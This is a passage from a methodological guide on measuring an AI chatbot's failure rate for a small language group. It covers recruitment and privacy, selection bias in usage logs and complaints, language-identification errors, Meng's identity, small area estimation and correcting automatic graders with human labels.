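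Fraud can distort a weighted estimate out of proportion to the number of false responses. An impostor who claims to know two members of the language group counts ten times as much as a genuine member who knows 20. The native speaker who judges the answers can also check whether participants speak the language.

### Keeping members safe

Coupons give potential participants some control over their privacy. The researcher does not learn who they are until they respond, and they can ignore the invitation without explaining why. A list of contacts removes this protection because the researcher receives their phone numbers before they have agreed to anything. Visokay and colleagues therefore consider their method unsuitable for groups such as people who inject drugs, whom such a list could expose.

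Coupons do not remove the danger. *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* describes an RDS survey that was interrupted twice in 2008, first by the arrest of three activists at a meeting on HIV and then by the arrest of men accused of homosexuality. Recruitment recovered after the first interruption but stayed low after the second. The survey excluded anyone who had received a coupon from a stranger, as did *Burden and characteristics of HIV infection among female sex workers in Kampala*. RDS requires recruiters to know their recruits, and enforcing this also makes coupons less likely to reach people who might misuse them.

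A coupon should not name the stigmatised group, since someone else may find it. The second reward can also reveal information, because a recruiter who receives a £5 voucher by text from the British system learns that someone they invited has taken part. Participants should know this before they agree to take part. An evaluator could make it harder to tell who responded by sending all recruitment rewards together at the end of the study, though slower payment might reduce recruitment.

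AI evaluations collect especially revealing material because a person's requests may mention names, health problems or legal troubles, and a recording of their voice can identify them. The recruitment records also show who knows whom. Thunnissen and colleagues used software that automatically separated contact details from survey answers. An evaluator should separate them from conversations in the same way, let participants remove requests before anyone else reads them, and explain whether the company that runs the model will keep a copy. Each recruit must have the chance to refuse these terms, because the friend who passed on the invitation cannot consent for them.

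## Conversations and complaints from systems in use

Recruited participants, whether they come from a panel or through friends, use the model because a researcher asked them to. The company that runs a chat service already has many records of what people ask when nobody is studying them. If the service in the running case handles a million conversations a month and 1% of them come from the language group, one month's records contain 10,000 of the group's conversations.

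Real users also make requests that test writers might not think of. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were paid to export their ChatGPT histories. A program grouped the conversations by topic without a fixed list of topics. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, and health was the largest in India and Brazil. Religious questions were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan.

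These records do not contain a failure rate, because someone still has to judge each answer, and users seldom do. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) studied Asta, a service that finds and summarises scientific papers, and found that users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of its reports.

Heavy users also supply most of the data. A quarter of the people who donated their ChatGPT histories had 15 conversations or fewer, and another quarter had at least 193. Evaluators can count each user equally only if they know which conversations come from the same person. The public version of the Asta data leaves out user identifiers to protect privacy, so outsiders cannot do this.

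The harder problem is that many members of the group are missing from the records or cannot be identified in them. Some never use the service, and some leave after early failures. Others write in a dominant language, or write in their own language, which the evaluator's software fails to detect.

### People who never start

In June 2025, 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT, according to a survey cited in *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025). To find out who these people are, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 23 of them in nine US states and surveyed 230 people through Prolific. Of those surveyed, 136 never or rarely used chatbots, and 94 used them at least a few times a week.

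The non-adopters were more likely to be women, to live outside cities and to lack a degree. When asked for their three most important kinds of task, they were over four times as likely as adopters to choose physical tasks and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Adopters more often chose writing, creative work and using technology. Many of the interviewees wanted to try chatbots but found new technology hard to learn. One had given up a nursing degree after struggling with the computer work.

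The absence of non-adopters doesn't bias a failure rate for current users, but it can greatly bias one for everyone who speaks the language. Suppose 60% of speakers use the service and the model fails them 15% of the time, while it would fail the other 40% on 30% of the requests they would like to make. The failure rate for all speakers would be 21%, but the records would show 15%.

Opt-in panels also include few people who have never used a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 500 Americans on Prolific in September 2025, and fewer than 5% had never used one. Their own study also required participants to speak English and have internet access, so it probably missed the people least likely to use a chatbot.

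### People who leave after early failures

Errors make people less willing to use a tool. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants bid to use an AI tool. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen the tool make one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. On Asta, people who clicked through to a paper, which suggests they had found something useful, were more likely to return.

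*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that interviewees who felt AI extended what they could do kept using it even after serious errors. For one of them, a chatbot failed to produce an investor presentation ten hours before the meeting. But a person who gets little from a model in their own language has less reason to keep using it after such errors.

If people do leave, the remaining users make the model look better than it is. Suppose the model fails half of the language group in 5% of their conversations and the other half in 25%, and everyone leaves at their first failure. After five conversations, 77% of the well-served half will still be there, but only 24% of the badly served half. The failure rate among the remaining members will have fallen from 15% to 9.7%, although the model has not improved.

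The evaluator can correct much of this bias, because the records still include the first conversation of everyone who tried the service. In this example, a random sample of first conversations would give the correct figure of 15%, though in practice people may start with something easy. Keeping only regular users would make the bias worse. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations. This suited its purpose of describing how repeat users spent their time, but an evaluator who copied the rule would discard most of the people who had left in frustration.

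### People who switch to a dominant language

Daepp and Slaughter examined 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. English was strongly overrepresented in African and Asian countries, and the languages that models handled poorly were especially underrepresented. Speakers of larger languages also switch to English. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reports an Italian survey in which 95% of users wrote to chatbots in Italian, but 52% also used English, partly because they thought the answers were more reliable.

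People also choose a language to suit the subject. In India, 88.6% of the donated conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of those in which they mainly shared feelings or reflections. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that most of this difference came from the topics people raised. Conversations in a group's own language are therefore a poor sample of what its members ask.

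A sample of own-language messages can overstate a group's failure rate, as the earlier example of switching showed, but it can also understate it. Suppose members ask everyday questions in their own language and struggle to write letters to public offices in the main language. The model fails on 5% of the questions and 25% of the letters. If members write equal numbers of each, the true failure rate is 15%, but the own-language sample gives 5%.

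### One Arabic conversation in 600

When some speakers of a language don't use a chatbot and others switch to another language to use it, their language can almost disappear from the recorded conversations, even if it has many speakers. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited a stratified random sample of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, and compared their languages with estimates for internet users worldwide.

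| Language | Share of the 600 conversations | Estimated share of internet users |
|---|---|---|
| English | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Chinese | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| Spanish | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Indonesian | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared in a single conversation. If the sample had matched the estimated mix of languages among internet users, about 31 conversations would have been in Arabic.

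The estimates for internet users are disputed, but not by enough to explain gaps this large. The conversations also date from 2023, which is a more important limitation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. The collections that outsiders can read have changed less. English still accounts for a clear majority of the 142,808 conversations in *ShareChat* (2025), which come from five platforms, and Japanese is a distant second.

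OpenAI's figures are of little use for small groups. Its chart of growth by language covers only languages with at least a million active users. OpenAI also assigns each person the language they use in the most messages, so someone who writes 60% of their messages in English and 40% in a small language counts as an English user.

### A language with a prior of zero

Chat services do not usually know what language a user speaks at home, so evaluators rely on programs that identify the language of a text. In *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) explain why these programs overlook small languages. For each language, the program in effect multiplies the likelihood, which is how probable the text would be if it were in that language, by the prior probability, which is how common the program assumes the language to be. It then picks the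 language with the highest result.

Suppose English has a prior of 0.4 and a rare language has a prior of one in a million. A text fits the rare language 100 times better, with a likelihood of 0.01 compared with 0.0001 for English. The results are

English: 0.0001 × 0.4 = 0.00004

rare language: 0.01 × 0.000001 = 0.00000001

English is ahead by a factor of 4,000. The program's overall accuracy barely drops, because so few of the texts are in the rare language.

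Louisiana Creole is in an even worse position because the leading language identification programs leave it off their lists. This amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, so they cannot recognise any text as Louisiana Creole. Programs often mistake it for French. A few thousand people speak the language, and some of them use it online to keep it alive. When Dent and colleagues gave Google Translate a sentence in Louisiana Creole, it identified the language as Bambara, a West African language, and produced a nonsensical translation.

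Raising the prior for every small language creates the opposite problem, too many false matches. Dent and colleagues give the example of a program looking for 10,000 documents in a rare language among 100 billion web pages. If it wrongly picks out 0.01% of the other pages, it will return 10 million false matches. They recommend using context to set the prior instead. Louisiana Creole is common in an online group for people learning it, so the prior there should be high. A chat service could also raise the prior for people who have used the language before or who live where it is spoken.

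### How misidentification changes the failure rate

False matches pull a group's measured failure rate towards everyone else's, just as outsiders do in a screened sample. Missed conversations don't bias that rate if the identification program misses them at random, but it probably won't, because unusual spelling and mixed languages can confuse both the program and the chatbot. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella knew that their program often misidentified Hindi and Urdu in Latin letters, as well as text that mixed languages, so for the three countries other than Brazil they recorded only whether a conversation was in English.

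Suppose 75% of the language group's conversations use standard spelling, and the model fails in 10% of them. The other 25% mix languages, and the model fails in 30% of those, so the overall failure rate is 15%. If the program recognises 80% of the standard conversations and 20% of the mixed ones, the failure rate among the conversations it finds is 11.5%.

A native speaker can remove the false matches by checking the conversations the program has found. Finding the missed ones is much more work because they are scattered among everyone else's. In this example, they make up about 0.35% of the conversations that the program assigned to other languages, so the native speaker would have to read roughly 28,400 of those to find 100. It may be less work to ask a random sample of users which languages they speak, which would also identify members who have switched to the main language.

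### Why complaints are a poor measure

Even when the evaluator knows who belongs to the group, someone has to decide which conversations to grade. Companies often start with those that users complained about or that software flagged. Complaints are good for discovering kinds of failure that no test included, but they can be badly misleading for comparing groups, because some groups complain more readily than others.

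The language group can have three times the failure rate of other users and still complain less often. For example, most users might report 10% of the failures they meet, while members of the group report only 2% because the complaint form is in the main language. If the model fails 150 times in every 1,000 conversations with the group and 50 times in every 1,000 with other users, the group will make 3 complaints and the other users 5.

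An evaluator who grades only the conversations that led to complaints will usually overestimate the failure rate, since nearly all of them will be failures. Most real selection is less extreme, but even slightly oversampling bad conversations can distort the result.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 exactly how the error of a sample average depends on the way people or conversations enter the sample. For a population of N conversations, of which the evaluator has recorded n,

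sample average − true average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies across all N conversations. ρ is the correlation between the outcome and an indicator that is 1 for recorded conversations and 0 for unrecorded ones. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) calls ρ the data defect correlation. If recorded and unrecorded conversations have the same failure rate, ρ and the error are both zero.

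Suppose ρ is 0.029 and the evaluator has recorded 5% of the conversations. The square root is √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.36, so the error is 0.029 × 4.36, or about 0.13 standard deviations. For a true failure rate of 15%, one standard deviation is √(0.15 × 0.85), or about 36 percentage points. The error is therefore about 4.5 percentage points, and the sample gives a failure rate of about 19.5% instead of 15%.

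A correlation of 0.029 between a conversation failing and being in the sample looks negligible. It arises here if sampling mildly favors failed conversations, with a 6.5% chance of including each one compared with 4.7% for each successful one.

More data does not help if it comes from the same process. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, give Meng's formula for the size of a simple random sample with the same expected squared error:

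effective sample size ≈ n/(N − n) × 1/ρ²

In the example this is about 63, whether the evaluator has 500 of 10,000 conversations or 500,000 of 10 million, because the formula uses only the share recorded and the correlation. In Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues' example, a sample of 3 million people from a population of 300 million, with a correlation of only 0.005, is equivalent to about 400 people chosen at random.

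The textbook margin of error shrinks as the number of conversations grows. With 500 conversations it is about 3 points, wide enough to give some warning of a 4.5-point error. With 500,000 it is 0.1 points, so the evaluator would be almost certain of a wrong answer. Meng called this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same reasoning to polling for the 2024 US presidential election.

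Meng's identity describes the error but cannot be used to remove it, because ρ depends on the outcomes of conversations that nobody graded. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, also object that the identity applies only to estimates of a population average and ignores measurement error. The first limit matters because a biased set of records might still reveal a sudden rise in failures, provided the selection stays the same. The second matters because if users give a thumbs up to a false answer without noticing the mistake, even a random sample of their ratings will be wrong.

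### Twice as many rejected answers

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested the effect of such a selection on real ratings. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people compared answers from several language models, rated each answer from 1 to 100 and chose which to continue with. Because PRISM has a rating for each of its 68,371 answers, they could compare every estimate with the true value.

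People rated the answers they chose 81.7 on average and the ones they rejected 54.1. Kawano, Li and Parker drew samples in which a chosen answer was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, much as a company's reviewers might see unsatisfactory answers about twice as often as satisfactory ones. They then estimated average satisfaction for 63 groups of conversations as if the samples were random, and repeated the process 100 times.

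When 5% of the answers were labelled, the correlation between being labelled and the rating had a magnitude of 0.029, as in the example above. The samples made users look less satisfied than they were, and adding labels did not remove the bias. The 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

The bias persists in a larger sample if reviewers keep the same preference for rejected answers. Increasing the sample from 5% to 20% of the answers reduces the square root in Meng's identity from 4.36 to 2, but the correlation rises from 0.029 to about 0.063, so their product does not change.

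Adding an AI grader does not solve the problem either. A common method has the grader score every answer and then uses the human labels to correct its average error, but if the labelled answers are unrepresentative, the correction will be too. In PRISM, the grader's scores for chosen and rejected answers differed by only about 5 points, while people's ratings differed by about 28. Kawano, Li and Parker conclude that evaluators should start from a probability sample, which their own estimators for small groups also require.

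### What a random audit can and cannot fix

In a random audit, the evaluator randomly draws conversations from the complete records, so complaints and reviewers' interests don't affect which ones people grade. The correlation in Meng's identity is then zero on average. Chance typically moves it about 1/√N away from zero in any one sample, and the ordinary margin of error already allows for that.

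A random audit of conversation records takes far less work than a survey. If the service's records show which users speak the language, the evaluator can draw 196 of them at random and then one conversation from each. This counts every member equally and gives a margin of error of about 5 points, without 19,600 screening interviews. At ten minutes a conversation, a native speaker could grade them all in about 33 hours. The evaluator can also sample extra conversations that users left early or that software flagged, as long as the weights account for the different chances of selection.

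The grader sees only what the user typed, so they may not know whether a letter suited the person's circumstances or whether someone gave up because the answer was useless. Reading private conversations raises the same concerns about consent as recruiting through friends. Donated histories let people decide whether to share their conversations, but they reintroduce selection bias. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited their participants through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks. Two-thirds of them were men, and the median age in Pakistan was 24.

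The main limitation of a random audit is that it covers only what is in the records. It misses requests that users stopped making because the model kept getting them wrong, speakers who never tried the service, and users whom the service has not identified as speakers. To measure a failure rate for all speakers of the language, an evaluator has to find some of these people in another way, such as through community centres or chains of acquaintances, and ask them to bring the requests they would make if they expected the model to work.

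## Estimates from few observations, with help from other groups and automatic graders

An evaluator who has to find speakers of a language through community centres or friends may end up with only 20 results, and a direct estimate from so few is too noisy to act on. The model's failure rates for other groups give some idea of what to expect for this one, and an automatic grader, usually a language model, can score thousands of answers that nobody has time to read. Both can make the estimate more precise, but they can also pull it towards the failure rate of better-served users.

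### A compromise between the group's results and a prediction

Government statisticians faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, because a large national survey may reach only a few people in a given town. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a way to estimate incomes in small places from census data. Their model became the standard in small area estimation, which produces figures for parts of a population with few observations. The "area" can be any group, such as the speakers of a language.

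A regression first predicts each group's failure rate from things the evaluator already knows, such as how much text exists in its language. The Fay-Herriot model then combines this prediction with the group's direct estimate:

estimate = g × direct estimate + (1 − g) × prediction

g = s² / (s² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the direct estimate, and s², the variance between groups, measures how far their true failure rates lie from the predictions. A group with many observations has a small d, so its own results get most of the weight. A group with few observations gets an estimate close to the prediction. Statisticians call this pull towards the prediction "shrinkage". The post-stratification model that Petrova and colleagues used for chatbot preferences also relies on it.

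Suppose the regression predicts a failure rate of 6% for the language group, and groups typically differ from their predictions by 3 percentage points, so s² is 9. The model failed three of the 20 members tested, which gives a direct estimate of 15% and a sampling variance of 15 × 85 / 20, or about 64. The weight g is then 9 / (9 + 64), or about 0.12. The combined estimate is 0.12 × 15% + 0.88 × 6%, or about 7%. If the model had failed 30 of 200 members, g would be 0.59 and the combined estimate about 11%. With 300 failures among 2,000 members, the combined estimate would be just over 14%.

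Nobody can observe s directly, because the true failure rates are unknown. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues give a simple way to estimate it in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024). For each group, they square the gap between the direct estimate and the prediction, then subtract the sampling variance. The average across groups is their estimate of s². For example, if the squared gaps average 50 and the sampling variances average 41, the estimate is 9. If the average is negative, they set s² to zero and use the prediction as each group's estimate.

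The estimate of the sampling variance, d, can also be wrong. If the model fails none of the 20 members, the usual formula gives d = 0 and therefore g = 1. The estimated failure rate would then be 0%, even though 20 people are too few to establish that. Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by pooling the variance across groups. They assume that single results vary equally in every group, so d depends only on the group's size.

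### How far an unusual group is pulled

Shrinkage helps most groups. For example, a typical group might have a true failure rate of 9%, 3 points above its prediction of 6%. With 20 people and the correct sampling variance, the direct estimate is typically off by 6.4 points, and the compromise between that estimate and the prediction is typically off by 2.7.

The language group is less typical, because its true rate of 15% is 9 points above the prediction. With 20 people, both methods are typically off by about 8 points. Direct estimates scatter on both sides of 15%, while shrinkage estimates nearly always fall between 5% and 9%. In the example with three failures, the model's 95% interval of about 2% to 13% is much narrower than the Wilson interval of 5% to 36%, but it excludes the true rate. With 200 people, shrinkage raises the typical error from the direct estimate's 2.5 points to 4.0.

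The estimate is pulled even more strongly toward the prediction if the language group is the only exception. Suppose 39 of 40 groups match their predictions exactly and the language group is 9 points off. Because s² averages over all the groups, it is only 81/40, or about 2. With 20 people, the language group's own results get 3% of the weight, and its estimate is 6.3%.

A better prediction would solve much of the problem. If the regression included whatever makes the AI model fail these users, it might predict 13%, and the compromise would also be about 13%. But the evaluator has to know what to include, and the other groups have to show the same pattern. For a group with no observations, the estimate is just the regression's prediction.

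### Tests against known failure rates

Several research teams have tested shrinkage on datasets large enough to show each group's true rate. They drew small samples, estimated the rates from those samples alone, and compared the estimates with the rates in the full data.

The structured regression method of Herlihy and colleagues describes each group by its separate traits, such as age and sex, and by an indicator for its combination of traits. A penalty on large coefficients shrinks these effects unless the data support them. The method reproduces the direct estimates when there is no penalty and gives every group the same rate when the penalty is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and checks its predictions against the rest.

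They tested this on a program that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days, drawing 20 samples of 5,000 admissions from the full set of 73,988. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than direct estimation, especially for groups of 25 patients or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and, averaged over all 32 groups, still contained the true values about as often as they should.

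Herlihy and colleagues could not detect differences between groups on one measure, the share of returning patients that the program failed to flag. They concluded that the samples were too small to tell, and warned against reading the result as evidence of equal performance.

Herlihy and colleagues also analysed five companies' speech recognisers, using 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and structured regression pulled both estimates towards the middle. The pull was stronger when they averaged each speaker's recordings into a single result, because this left fewer observations. When they treated all the recordings as independent, the results suggested that race and gender had a combined effect beyond the sum of their separate effects, but the analysis by speaker found no clear evidence of this.

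Fogliato and colleagues tested the compromise formula on language models' answers to questions grouped by topic or task. They call it empirical Bayes because it uses the data to set the assumptions about how much groups differ. Across multiple-choice datasets, the formula's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of direct estimates and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. Its estimates mostly followed the regression for groups of 15 questions or fewer and stayed close to the direct estimates for larger groups. Direct estimates did better than the formula on one collection of text-generation tasks, where groups tended to be large.

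The empirical Bayes intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones, and on most datasets they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. But the method guarantees 95% coverage only on average across groups. With 40 groups, the intervals could miss the true accuracy for the same two groups every time and still meet that guarantee. Fogliato and colleagues warn that anyone interested in only some of the groups should not aim for the lowest average error across all of them.

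*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) separately estimates how much performance varies with each trait and with each combination of traits, then shrinks the groups' estimates accordingly. In tests on hospital records, a language model's predictions of people's incomes and a speech recogniser, it matched or beat the other methods overall, with the largest gains in small groups.

SureMap can also draw on results from other organisations that use the same AI model. Khodak and colleagues trained a program to predict incomes in California and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. Sharing results between them typically halved the error of the direct estimates, but made the estimates worse in two places. An evaluator could similarly combine results for the same language group from several chat services, if the services agreed to share summary figures.

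Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases results towards smaller disparities and could make a system look fairer than it is. Their tests left out any group with fewer than 40 observations in the full data because its true rate was too uncertain to check estimates against, so the evidence is weakest for the rarest groups.

### Correcting an automatic grader

Other groups' results are only a guide to this one, whereas an automatic grader can score the group's own conversations. Its scores may be systematically wrong, so the evaluator needs some human labels to correct them. Prediction-powered inference does this by averaging the grader's scores over all conversations, then adding the average difference between human and grader in a random labelled subset:

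F = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum runs over all N conversations, and fᵢ is the grader's score (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). The second runs over the n labelled conversations, and yᵢ is the human label. Kawano and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. The labelled conversations must be a random subset because a biased choice would bias the correction, as with reviewers who mostly see rejected answers.

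Suppose the grader marks 9% of the language group's 10,000 conversations as failures. A native speaker labels a random sample of 200 conversations and finds 32 failures (16%), while the grader marks 20 of the same 200 (10%). The grader's rate is 6 points too low on the sample, so we add 6 points to its overall rate of 9% and estimate 15%. The native speaker's labels alone would have given 16%, but the grader's rate was higher on the sample than overall, which suggests that the 200 conversations were slightly worse than average.

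The gain in precision depends on whether the grader and the native speaker mark the same conversations as failures. If 18 of the 20 conversations the grader marks are among the 32 the native speaker marks, the margin of error falls from 5.1 points to 3.8. Reaching 3.8 points without the grader would take about 350 labels. If they agree on only six failures, the margin grows to 6.1 points, and the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader.

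To limit this damage, a tuned version of the method multiplies the grader's scores by a number λ. The best λ is roughly the covariance between human labels and grader scores, divided by the variance of the grader scores. It is about 0.8 for the good grader in this example and 0.16 for the poor one. With the poor grader, tuning brings the margin back to about 5 points.

The evaluator has to estimate λ from the labels too. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that with very few labels, the estimated λ can be so unreliable that the tuned method does worse than the plain average of the human labels. Earlier studies had usually used 200 labels or more. One of their proposed remedies is to add a positive number to the variance in the formula for λ, which moves λ towards zero and so reduces the grader's influence.

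Arawjo suggests using a grader only if the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels is at least 0.4, and considers a grader with a value below 0.2 too poor to use. In the example, the squared correlations are 0.45 and 0.02. The 15-observation minimum in Arawjo's program also applies to the human labels. The same caution applies when the grader is a language model told to rate answers as a member of the group would (see the later section on simulated users).

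Many researchers skip the correction if a grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo's simulations show that skipping it produces too many false findings and that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk is greatest when agreement is "almost perfect". A grader can also agree closely with people overall and still grade a rare group poorly. If it judged everyone else's conversations perfectly but missed 60% of the language group's failures, it would still agree with people on 99.9% of all conversations.

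Uncorrected scores also depend on which grader the evaluator chooses. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined three graders' safety ratings of 141 answers. Overall differences between the graders accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%. Scoring more answers with one grader does not reduce the uncertainty from choosing that grader, so ordinary confidence intervals become too narrow as the test grows. Averaging several graders' scores reduces this uncertainty, but it cannot remove errors they all share, such as misinterpreting the group's language.

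### Why an English correction fails in another language

A correction to the grader estimated in one language may not hold in others, but evaluators may have to rely on one because human labels are easiest to get in the service's main language. Suppose the main language is English, and the grader recognises 80% of failures in English conversations with no false alarms. If 5% of those conversations are failures, the grader marks 4% as failures, so the correction adds 1 percentage point.

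In the language group's conversations, the grader detects only 40% of failures, so it marks 6% of conversations as failures when the true rate is 15%. Adding the English correction gives 7%, and dividing by the 80% of failures that the grader detects in English gives 7.5%. Both estimates are at most half the true rate. The group needs a correction of 9 points, which can be found only with labels in its own language.

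Labelling a random sample of the whole service's conversations does not help much either. In a sample of 1,000, about 10 conversations would come from the language group and the average correction would be about 1.1 points, so the evaluator has to sample the group separately.

Groups can still share the multiplier λ. Kawano and colleagues estimate one λ from all the groups together, but calculate each group's correction from its own labels. A poorly chosen λ makes an estimate less precise, whereas a correction taken from another language biases it, and more English labels cannot remove that bias.

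### Failures that only native speakers noticed

*The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how badly automatic scores can fail in this situation. It examines the Indian languages Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters. It cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones used Latin letters.

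Sharma and colleagues gave four language models 142 English questions with answers and asked for natural versions of both in each language. They used two standard programs to measure how closely the new answers matched the English ones in meaning. One model, Qwen3.5-35B, returned some of the English answers unchanged. In the Telugu test, both programs gave these answers a perfect 1.000, while the main program gave the model's genuine Telugu answers an average of 0.67. Gemini 2.5 Flash mixed other scripts into 17% of its Telugu answers, and some answers with whole paragraphs in the wrong script still scored at least 0.80.

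One native speaker per language then rated 24 answers on a 12-point scale. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.3, mostly because the speakers found GPT-5.5's wording more natural and better suited to the conversation. The main program's average scores were 0.790 for GPT-5.5 and 0.786 for Claude Opus 4.8.

A language model used as a grader also did badly, with ratings that differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average. It gave 10.4 points to an answer that the native speaker gave 3.

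The study had only one speaker per language, so it cannot separate widely shared judgements from personal taste. Sharma and colleagues also chose most of the 24 answers because they contained suspected failures, involved difficult prompts or received conflicting automatic scores. An evaluator therefore cannot use the ratings to estimate a failure rate or the grader's usual error, or as the random subset in prediction-powered inference. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Claude is also uneven, because the automatic averages cover all the answers and the human averages cover only the selected ones.

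Even so, the unchanged English answers show that these similarity scores should not be used alone. Simple rules can catch some failures. Sharma and colleagues gave a score of zero to any answer that was empty, copied from the English, stuck repeating itself or in the wrong script. Leaving such answers out instead would have raised Gemini's Telugu average from 0.63 to about 0.82. Such rules cannot detect stilted wording, so a native speaker still has to read a random sample of answers.

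### Combining the grader with other groups

Prediction-powered smoothing, which Kawano and colleagues introduced in September 2026, combines data from other groups with scores from an automatic grader. It replaces the direct estimate in the Fay-Herriot compromise with the tuned, grader-corrected estimate, which usually has a smaller sampling variance. It can also use the grader's average score for each group to improve the regression's prediction. An extended version gives closely related groups more influence on each other's estimates, which could suit dialects of the same language.

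Kawano and colleagues first estimated how accurately Microsoft's Phi-4 model answered 34 types of question. They sampled 10% of 9,324 questions, or about 27 of each type, and repeated this 100 times. In place of a grader, they used earlier models' results on the same questions. One version used a single small model's answers, which predicted Phi-4's only weakly. The other used the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly, which predicted Phi-4's answers much better. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

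| Method | Weak guide | Strong guide |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay-Herriot | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Smoothing with related groups | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The weak guide made untuned prediction-powered inference worse than direct estimation. Shrinking every question type towards the same average, without any guide, reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, especially the guide's average for each type. Averaged over the question types, each method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy between 93% and 95% of the time.

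The second test used PRISM, the collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Kawano and colleagues divided the answers into 63 groups by chatbot and type of conversation, and drew random samples averaging 108 ratings per group. They had a small language model, GPT-5 nano, predict the ratings of all 68,371 answers, which cost about six dollars.

The grader's predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings. The square of this correlation, 0.16, is below Arawjo's minimum of 0.2, and tuned prediction-powered inference reduced the typical error only from 2.5 to 2.4 points on the 100-point scale. But the grader's averages for whole groups had a correlation of 0.93 with the true averages. Smoothing with these averages and simple facts about each answer, such as its length, reduced the error to 1.5 points. So a grader that judges single answers poorly can still be useful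 for comparing groups.

The gains were largest in the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, where the average interval narrowed from 15 points to 7. These groups also tended to have the least satisfied users. But they were groups of conversations, and even the smallest would have had about 42 labelled answers, so the test does not show how well the method works for 20 speakers of a language.

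This approach could work badly if the grader handles the group's language poorly, because the grader's error enters the estimate again through the prediction. Suppose the grader marks 6% of the language group's conversations as failures. A regression fitted to languages in which it detects 80% of failures would predict a true rate of 7.5%. Even if 20 labels from the group correct the grader's rate to exactly 15%, that estimate gets less than a fifth of the weight when s is 3 points, so the final figure would be about 9%.

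### Checking whether a group is an exception

Shrinkage is easiest to justify when an evaluator has dozens of groups and wants to decide which to investigate first, because lower average error means fewer wasted investigations. It is much harder to justify when the evaluator has chosen one group because they suspect the model behaves differently for it, since accurate estimates for the other groups do not make up for a misleading estimate of this one.

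One check compares the gap between the direct estimate and the prediction with the gap expected under the model, √(s² + d). With 20 members of the language group, the observed gap is 9 points and the expected gap is about 8.5, so nothing looks wrong. With 200 members, the expected gap is 3.9 points. If the model's assumptions held, chance would produce a gap as large as 9 points in only about one group in 50. The check can therefore reveal an unusual group only when there is a reasonable amount of data from it.

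Kawano and colleagues developed a form of cross-validation to compare whole methods. They split each group's labels at random into five parts, make an estimate from four and compare it with the direct estimate from the fifth. That direct estimate is noisy, so a simple comparison made the chosen method's error in the PRISM test look four times as large as it was. After they subtracted the noise, the reported error was 7% too high on average. In a sample they examined closely, the corrected scores ranked all seven candidate methods in the right order.

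But they averaged these scores over all the groups, weighted by the number of conversations. A group with 1% of the conversations would have 1% of the influence, so the winning method could still work badly for that group. The group's own score does not help much if the group has only 20 people, because each of the five parts would contain only four of them.

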